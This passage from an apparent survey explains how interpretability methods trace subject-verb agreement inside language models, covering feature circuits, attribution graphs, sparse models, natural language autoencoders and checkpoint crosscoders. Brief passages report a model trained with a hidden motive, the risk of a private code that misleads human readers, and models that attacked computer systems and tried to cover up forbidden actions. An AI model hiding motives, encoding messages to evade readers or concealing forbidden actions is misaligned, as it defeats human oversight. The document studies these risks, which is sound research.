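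Their circuits also give reason for caution about faithfulness scores. The circuit for the "knew" sentences had 155 features and a score of 0.20. The one for the "signed" sentences had 65 features and a score of 3.48, so it moved the preference about three and a half times as far from the baseline as the whole model did. The features left out must, on balance, push the other way. A score close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over 1,000 in Gemma.

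Hanna and Mueller then asked Gemma about complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone fed the chicken to the boy. Gemma answered 83% of the questions correctly for the "knew" type and 71% for the "signed" type. But the features behind its answers barely overlapped with those that had predicted the next word, and altering the earlier syntactic features had little effect on its accuracy. The most influential features simply promoted "Yes" or "No". So finding the syntax a model uses to predict the next word doesn't reveal how it answers questions about the same sentence.

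### Tracing a single prompt

Anthropic's attribution graphs describe the computation on one prompt, whereas feature circuits for agreement describe an average over many sentences. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a more readable substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict a block's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one, so one feature can replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers.

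The substitute for an 18-layer research model picked the same most likely token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that make up the difference, and they hold the attention shares fixed at the values from the original run. These steps guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the substitute works in the same way.

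With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

input to feature = sum over sources of (value of source) × (weight from source to feature)

Suppose a feature at "cabinet" promotes plural verbs. With invented numbers, its input might be:

| Source | Value | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plural-noun feature at "keys" | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Singular-noun feature at "cabinet" | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
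| Error terms | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.6 |

Each contribution is an edge in the graph. A full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

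An attention head moves the information from "keys" to "cabinet", and the weight of 0.9 in the table includes the share of attention the head gives to "keys". If that share is 0.6 and the rest of the path multiplies the signal by 1.5, the weight is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Because the graph treats the 0.6 as fixed, it would show that the plural signal came from "keys" but not why the head attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet", which is the grammatical part of the problem.

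Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and illustrate it with a repeated name. When "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" comes up again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

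### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one case, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had much the same structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the right word. Of the 27 features in the seemingly multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

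Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately in the original model:

| Change | What the model produced |
| --- | --- |
| Antonym features replaced with synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" features replaced with "hot" features | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language features replaced with those of another language | The antonym of "small" in the new language |

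The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts and still worked in French and Chinese. Earlier experiments had found grammatical features common to several languages. These swaps also show shared features combining with language-specific ones to produce an answer. However, some of the evidence depends on unnaturally strong features. The experiment set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, and the change took effect only at about four times.

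The graphs also leave the central operation partly unexplained, even in this successful example. The antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend, a change the method can't trace.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are selected successes, and they say each captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features, other groups have since built versions of the method for open models, including some from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Linguists can therefore try it on their own sentences.

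### Models with most weights set to zero

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections to trace.

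They argue that existing methods hide too much of the computation. In their view, feature circuits need thousands of nodes to explain a behaviour, and even the extended attribution graphs rarely explain attention simply.

Researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they pruned the models to look for the smallest circuit that still performed well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

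One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron is active for either kind of quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where it determines the closing mark.

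Agreement also requires the model to copy a two-valued property from an earlier token. But a quotation mark is recognisable from the token itself, while "keys" is a subject only because of its place in the sentence, and in "The cabinet near the keys" it is not the subject. An agreement circuit would need to replace the first neuron with something that picks out subjects, which is much harder to build.

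Another circuit, for closing nested lists, has just 7 nodes and 4 edges. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new error supports an explanation more strongly than reproducing known behaviour.

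Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero also makes its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and don't expect the approach to produce models as capable as the best ordinary ones. They have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with maps that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other closing mark.

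A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), tested whether single weights have a consistent role across all of a model's text. The researchers set one weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text.

| Model | Share of non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
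| --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple English stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but most non-zero weights still have no reliable rule for when they matter, and the existing rules don't explain what a weight contributes. For example, one weight in the story model mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted", but its rule doesn't explain what it did there. Neither study traced a grammatical construction. Drori's model would be a natural place to try, because it at least learned from English sentences.

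### What one circuit leaves out

The agreement circuits explain only which form of a verb the model predicts. Marks and colleagues compared one verb form with another and fixed the nodes outside the circuit at their average for each position in the sentence. Those averages kept whatever the test sentences had in common, so a circuit found this way can explain why the model predicts "lie" rather than "lies" after "The keys to the cabinet", but not why it predicts a verb there at all.

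Other constructions may also use the same parts differently. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that one weight can contribute to many circuits. Solinsky and Pakhomov found an example in Pythia-70m, where the plural signal for the main verb interfered with the verb inside a relative clause. Studying each verb separately could produce two accurate circuits that both miss this interference.

Graphs for single prompts are also hard to generalise because the active features can differ between prompts that have the same completion. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. If features for plural verbs are similarly specialised, the graph for "The keys to the cabinet" may contain different features from the graph for "The secretaries near the cars". The transcoder's weights between features are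 the same for every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them difficult to interpret.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that some researchers accept only a complete causal path from input to output as a mechanistic explanation. By that standard, an account of agreement would also have to explain how the model identifies "keys" as the subject, and how it identifies subjects of any length and structure. The overlap between relative clauses and prepositional phrases suggests that some of the explanation for one structure carries over to another.

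A model may use more than one mechanism to produce what looks like a single pattern. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped similar predictions and traced a circuit for each group. One group consisted of predictions of the word "to", and its circuit contained two separate mechanisms. One responded to words that can take an infinitive, as in "want to go", and the other to the object of a verb or preposition.

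## Whether the explanation can be short enough for people to follow

The 86-node agreement circuit in Pythia-70m was small enough to label by hand but reproduced only about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb. Some researchers think any explanation of a large model will either be too long for anyone to follow or leave out too much.

### The argument from complexity

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce distributed representations in 1986, made the argument briefly in a 2018 interview about image recognition. If simple rules could determine whether a picture contained a pedestrian, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Programmers had tried for decades to write such rules, and neural networks succeeded by learning from examples. Hinton therefore did not expect a simple explanation of why a network had labelled a picture as it did.

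Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott quote this remark in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) and extend the argument to language models. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a useful explanation would ideally fit into a person's short-term memory. They doubt that anyone could reduce a model's behaviour to about a paragraph of text, which is less than a kilobyte, or a billionth of a terabyte. If someone could, they argue, the model was probably far bigger than it needed to be.

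Another worry is that a short explanation would leave out exceptions. Models need much of their complexity for cases that no simple rule gets right. For example, the rule that a verb agrees with its subject doesn't easily account for "A number of keys are missing", where "number" is singular but the verb is plural. In AI safety, risks often arise in unusual cases.

Nearly all possible terabyte files have no exact description as short as a kilobyte. A kilobyte has 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 8,000 one-kilobyte descriptions, while there are 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible terabyte files. But an explanation of a model's behaviour doesn't have to reproduce its weights exactly. Many of the bits in the weights record accidents of training, such as the random seed, that hardly affect what the model writes. Some researchers look for a compact explanation in the training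 procedure instead, which is much shorter than the weights it produces.

Many other bits store vocabulary. To choose "lie", a model needs the information that "keys" is plural, and for other sentences it needs to have stored whether each of tens of thousands of other nouns is singular or plural. A full account would include that list, but a reader could understand how the model uses it without memorising it, just as people understand how a dictionary works without reading every entry.

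Hinton's argument also applies better to recognizing pedestrians than to grammar. Linguists had a short rule for choosing between "lie" and "lies" long before neural networks existed. The hard part is finding the subject, and trained models do this more reliably in ordinary text than hand-written grammars ever did. Even so, programmers' failure to find a rule doesn't prove that it is complicated, since it could be short but hard to discover.

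Hendrycks and Hiscott support the argument with examples from past research. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that carried out one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott say interpretability research has produced roughly nothing. That is too harsh for the work on grammar, where a direction found in English also changed verbs in Spanish. But the most detailed accounts of grammatical agreement come from very small models.

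### Patterns without a matching mechanism

The argument assumes that an explanation must reproduce the whole computation. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't apply this standard everywhere. They point out that meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule of air, and they recommend studying AI models in the same top-down way, through patterns of activity across many neurons. The direction for grammatical number in Gemma is one such pattern, so their proposal is compatible with much of the work on grammar. They object to trying to build a complete account up from neurons and circuits.

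Futrell and Mahowald quote Hinton, Hendrycks and Hiscott as examples of a pessimism that they want linguistics to help overcome. They reply with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns, that a pattern can be real and explain things even if it doesn't correspond neatly to any one mechanism. Their main example is belief. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in their heads corresponds to this particular belief. Saying that they believe it still helps predict what they will say. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that the objects of linguistic theory are real in the same sense, in brains and in language models.

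Two commentators, Nefdt and Ladyman, wondered whether the comparison between grammars and real patterns was the wrong way round. A standard illustration of real patterns is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules and form elaborate moving shapes. The patterns are more complex than the rules that produce them, whereas a grammar is supposed to be a simple description of a messy brain or network. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs, like grammars, are useful simplifications of something very complicated.

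Dennett says data contain a pattern if they can be described in less space than a full list would take, even with some errors. Suppose a text contains 10,000 present-tense verbs, half of them singular and half plural, in no obvious order. Listing the form of each verb takes 10,000 bits. The sentence "The verb agrees with its subject" has 32 characters, or 256 bits at eight bits each. If the rule is wrong for 100 verbs, recording the position of each exception takes about 14 bits, or 1,400 in all. Together, the rule and its exceptions take about 1,650 bits, roughly a sixth of the full list. The rule only works for a reader who already knows what a subject is and can find it.

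A short, accurate description is therefore possible even when the underlying system is enormous. But describing the pattern in a model's verbs does not explain how the model produces them. The agreement rule describes a transformer, an LSTM and a careful copy editor equally well. It also fails to predict some of a model's mistakes. After "The lawyers that the minister", for example, the word "lawyers" makes Pythia-70m more likely to produce a plural verb. Someone who had traced the plural signal through the model would have reason to expect this mistake.

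Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore right that a short rule can miss important exceptions. But explaining this exception doesn't require a complete account of Pythia-70m. A sentence or two can describe which tokens carry the plural signal and which verbs it affects, and researchers can test that description with interventions. Futrell and Mahowald doubt that interpretability methods will give clean answers about which algorithms a model really uses, and expect that linguists will have to get used to less clear-cut ones.

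### Explanations written by a model

A language model might be able to summarise activations that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried this at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation, in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
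2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Instead of a sparse autoencoder's list of features, the result is a few short paragraphs of English. Training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to a length of one, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary small adjustments. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because its output is a choice of words and can't change by a tiny amount. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

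The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, since the original model had never received one of its own later activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on summaries of text snippets that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They measured the results by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

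A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation every time, and a score of 1 is perfect. Training on the summaries usually brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them separately. They used five tasks where they could tell what information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing autoencoders.

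They also tested whether the descriptions were connected to what the model wrote. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the original activation. When they made the added difference large enough, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, which is closer to ordinary patching, had no effect on Opus.

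A researcher could test subject-verb agreement the same way, by changing the subject from plural to singular in the description at "cabinet" and seeing whether "lies" became more likely than "lie".

The descriptions have also helped researchers find things they were not looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the descriptions well before the model began its reply, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with an English prompt and an answer still in the original language.

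In another test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked AI agents to discover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that created the motive. Agents with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

A description can reconstruct a model's activations well and still leave out grammar. Suppose that whether the subject is singular or plural accounts for 2% of the variance in activations at tokens like "cabinet". A description could omit this and still score 0.98. Actual scores are 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves room for much larger omissions.

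The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. If the verbalizer mentioned spring for every plural subject and autumn for every singular one, the reconstructor could recover the subject's number from text that would mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so there is little sign of a code yet. But in early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs became garbled while the scores rose.

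Another possible shortcut is to copy the input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's early and middle layers, so if the description quoted "The keys to the cabinet" word for word, the reconstructor could compute much the same activation from the quotation. A researcher would then learn nothing new from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the descriptions are too short to quote a whole training passage but sometimes quote parts of one, and a five-token fragment like this would easily fit.

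For grammar, the verbalizer's own knowledge of English may cause the most trouble. If the activation contained only traces of "keys" and "cabinet", the verbalizer could infer that a plural verb should come next and say so, even if the original model had not yet computed it. A large probe can mislead in the same way. The summaries may make this worse, because the prompt for writing them asked Claude Opus 4.5 to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" and listed syntactic constraints as one possibility. A mention of a plural verb could therefore come from the style of the summaries rather than the activation.

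The descriptions contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general topic were right more often than specific ones, and a statement was more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby tokens. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. The reconstructions improved during training, while the rate of false statements stayed about the same.

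These checks cover only statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Statements about what the model was computing are much harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them with other methods. In one case, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported that account.

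The descriptions are also long in total. Each is about 500 tokens, so describing the five tokens of "The keys to the cabinet" at a single layer would take around 2,500 tokens. Covering all 48 layers of GPT2-XL would take 48 autoencoders and about 120,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Even then, the descriptions would not explain how the activations at one layer lead to those at the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't currently reveal the algorithms a model implements.

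### Old words and new ones

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic also introduced in 2026, reads concepts from an activation without writing a description. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each showing how much a later number in a computation would change if an earlier one changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many tokens to get one matrix for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on a better version. Some tokens give very noisy slopes, so they grouped similar activations, computed a separate Jacobian for each group and gave little weight to groups that produced poor readings. Their version still uses one matrix per layer, which leaves much less room for guesswork than a verbalizer does.

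Methods that turn activations into words may be limited by what a model can put into words. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's research, the paper that introduced the lens found that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, while a much larger volume of processing is automatic. People rarely notice themselves choosing "lie" over "lies". If subject-verb agreement is automatic in models too, these methods could miss it.

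Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words are not enough, because people and models have different concepts. They propose inventing new words, both for concepts that people need to learn from models and for human concepts that people want to teach them. These words should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. To try this, they added new words to a model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

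A new word could shorten an explanation, just as "subject" shortens the agreement rule. For example, Pythia-70m seems to use some of the same features for the ends of relative clauses and prepositional phrases, and one word for both structures would simplify an explanation of its agreement circuit. Linguists already call both structures postmodifiers when they follow and modify a noun, but they may have no term for other groupings that models use.

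People have to learn what a new word means from examples, as students do with the grammatical term "subject", even if the word already controls a model through its vector. New words can therefore shorten an explanation, but they give readers more to learn before they can follow it.

### Two teams change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their main goal is to make sure artificial general intelligence goes well, and that they want their work to be useful within about ten years. They now choose problems with a measurable result, such as discovering a model's hidden goal, and try the simplest methods first.

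Disappointing progress was one reason for the change. Sparse autoencoders still left out a significant part of each activation, with no sign that this error would disappear. The team had also expected detectors built from a few autoencoder features to work better than others on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Another obstacle was self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers disable, making it seem unimportant.

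Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Nanda and colleagues are more cautious in their team's announcement, where they say they can't rule out that the ambitious goals would be reached with more time and investment, and call reverse-engineering one bet among several.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more attention to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their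 reasoning, so people may be less able to catch bad behaviour by reading what the models write. Another is the need to investigate why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

These decisions are weak evidence that full understanding is impossible. A team that needs results within 18 months would put aside a 20-year project even if the project were certain to succeed. Lindsey's reasons are about urgent needs, which would exist whether or not full understanding was possible. DeepMind's technical reasons are more relevant, because reconstruction error and self-repair also make it harder to explain grammar. These reasons are good evidence that current methods won't produce a complete explanation of a large model soon. But they are based on a few years' experience with particular methods, and don't show that any complete explanation would have to be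 too long to understand.

Partial explanations can also be valuable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed in 2025 to research suggesting that interpretability can help people understand the patterns AI models find in DNA and protein data. This requires explaining only those patterns rather than the whole model.

Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that parts of their approach matter less to people who want scientific understanding for its own sake, but would still expect them to test their explanations by making predictions. They are wary of studying very small models such as GPT-2 Small because the findings may not apply to the most advanced ones. That concern makes sense for a safety team, but a linguist who wants to know how a network could learn to put "lie" after "The keys to the cabinet" can start with any model that gets the verb right.

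## Following grammatical structure through training checkpoints

Most of the experiments so far examined finished models. Some developers also publish checkpoints, so researchers can repeat these experiments on the same model before, during and after the time it learns to put "lie" after "The keys to the cabinet".

Researchers choose a set of checkpoints and, at each one, measure both an ability, for example by accuracy on minimal pairs, and an internal structure, for example by a probe's accuracy or what an attention head attends to. Then they compare when the two change. A structure that appears after the ability cannot be what originally produced it, but if the structure came first, the ability may depend on it.

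Many of these studies use Pythia because its published checkpoints include plenty from early in training. A full Pythia run has 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each, so the model has processed about 1 billion tokens by step 500 and 4 billion by step 2,000.

Probes of training checkpoints need the same controls as probes of finished models. At each checkpoint, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained a second probe whose labels depended only on the last token before the verb, such as "cabinet", and subtracted that probe's accuracy from the agreement probe's.

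Timing alone can't show that the structure causes the ability, since both might result from some third change. A stronger test is to stop the structure from forming and see whether the ability still appears.

### Attention heads that follow syntax

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran this test on BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Earlier research had found that some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation. One head might link verbs to their objects, and another nouns to their adjectives.

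To measure this, Chen and colleagues found, for each word in a set of parsed newspaper articles, the other word linked to it by the largest share of attention in either direction. They counted how often that other word was the one the first word depends on in the syntax tree, using the best-performing attention head for each grammatical relation. In "The keys to the cabinet lie there", the head used for subjects would score a point if its strongest link from "keys" was to "lie".

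They trained BERT three times from different random seeds. In every run, this score shot up at around 20,000 steps and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP began to climb steeply shortly afterwards. The prediction loss fell sharply during both changes, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

### Suppressing the structure during training

Chen and colleagues then trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

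loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the strongest attention between words linked in the syntax tree)

A positive λ penalises attention between linked words and a negative λ rewards it. Some models had the penalty throughout training, some had the reward throughout, and some had the penalty only at the beginning. The table gives averages over three runs of each kind, and lower loss is better.

| Attention between linked words | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
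| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

The models with a constant penalty never had the sudden rise in BLiMP accuracy. This probably wasn't because the penalty made them worse at everything. Their loss was higher than that of the ordinary models, but the models with a constant reward had an even higher loss and did as well on BLiMP as the ordinary ones.

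Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for handling complex grammar. That claim is a little too strong, because 62% is still above chance, and they acknowledge that the models eventually found other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty affected more than syntax. Words linked in the tree are often next to each other, and the penalised models paid less attention to nearby words in general. They seem to have relied more on the wider context, using words from further away and relying less on their order.

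This other strategy emerged at about 6,000 steps and apparently competes with the syntactic one. Models whose penalty ended at 3,000 steps developed the syntactic heads sooner than usual and were slightly better at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was gone by 300,000. When the penalty lasted much longer, the heads never appeared in the usual sudden way. The worst models were those whose penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, in the middle of the change.

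None of this was visible in the finished models. Across 25 ordinary BERT runs, those with more syntactic attention did no better on BLiMP. In *Misleading Endpoints*, a talk that covers this work, Chen concludes that a structure can influence learning early in training and still seem unrelated to performance at the end. All 25 models may have had enough of the structure that having more made no difference. Something similar could explain why Agarwal and colleagues found no relationship between tree scores and BLiMP accuracy.

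### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Chen and colleagues knew in advance which structure to look for. Sparse autoencoders can find features nobody has named, but their dictionaries vary from one training run to the next. If researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, a feature that seemed to vanish might still be in the model but missing from the later checkpoint's dictionary.

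Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided this problem with a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints. They ran the same text through each checkpoint and recorded the activation for each token at a middle layer. If x_c is the activation at checkpoint c, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(sum over c of W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

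The encoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature values f. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the list. Each feature therefore has one value per token but a different direction, d_i,c, at each checkpoint. Training minimises

loss = sum over c of ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ × (sum over c and i of f_i × ‖d_i,c‖)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part is a penalty on every active feature, proportional to the feature's value times the sum of its direction's lengths across checkpoints. If a feature has a value of 2 and its directions have lengths 0, 1 and 0.5, the penalty is 2 × 1.5 × λ. At a checkpoint where the feature doesn't help with reconstruction, a long direction adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026)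 explains. The lengths therefore indicate when the model had each feature.

They don't indicate whether the feature affected verbs. For that, Bayazit and colleagues used the indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the right verb weakens when the feature is set to zero:

m = log P(wrong verb) − log P(right verb)

indirect effect = m with the feature at zero − m normally

Suppose m is −1.4 after "The keys to the cabinet" and rises to −1.0 without the feature. The effect is 0.4, so the feature was helping the model choose "lie". In practice, they estimated the effects from slopes at ten points, as Marks and colleagues did for feature circuits. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints:

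relative indirect effect at c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effect| over all checkpoints)

Effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 would give shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

### A feature that matters only for a while

In Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs rose from near 50% at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. The model had made progress on irregular plurals by 1 billion tokens, but sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb took until 4 billion. Accuracy then stayed about the same for the rest of training.

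Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. They labelled the most influential features by reading the passages that activated them most. These are five of them:

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
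| Nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Many of the early features respond to particular words or endings, and later ones to broader classes. This change makes sense for subject-verb agreement, since recognising "-ists" helps with "scientists" and "artists" but not with "keys". A feature for prepositions could help the model recognise that "to the cabinet" separates the subject from its verb.

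The compound-noun feature had shares of 0, 1 and 0 at the three checkpoints, so its only measured influence on the choice of verb was at 4 billion tokens. Someone who examined only the finished model would have no reason to suspect that the feature had ever mattered for agreement. They couldn't detect the change from accuracy either, which was about the same at 4 billion tokens as at the end.

The shares may make such changes look cleaner than they were. Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero before dividing, so a feature with effects of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.09 would also get shares of 0, 1 and 0, even though its effects hardly changed. Taking absolute values hides whether a feature helped or hurt. Because the crosscoder covers one layer, a feature that stops mattering there may have been replaced by something in another layer.

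The reconstructions were also less faithful for the last checkpoint. Replacing the real activations with them raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The early model already predicted badly, so reconstruction errors had less room to raise its loss, but the crosscoder may still be missing more of what the finished model uses.

The same method showed features merging across languages in BLOOM, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens of training, BLOOM had a feature that detected main verbs only in English, and the features it shared between languages mostly detected punctuation. By 341 billion tokens, the most important agreement features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more than they had at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others.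 The grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found in many languages may therefore form late, after a model gets most verbs right.

### The same verb from a changing circuit

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed the circuit for sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are" through Pythia's training. They counted the model as correct only if it preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1B scored 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. Its mistakes at that point were all in sentences with an attractor, a noun that the verb might wrongly agree with, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet".

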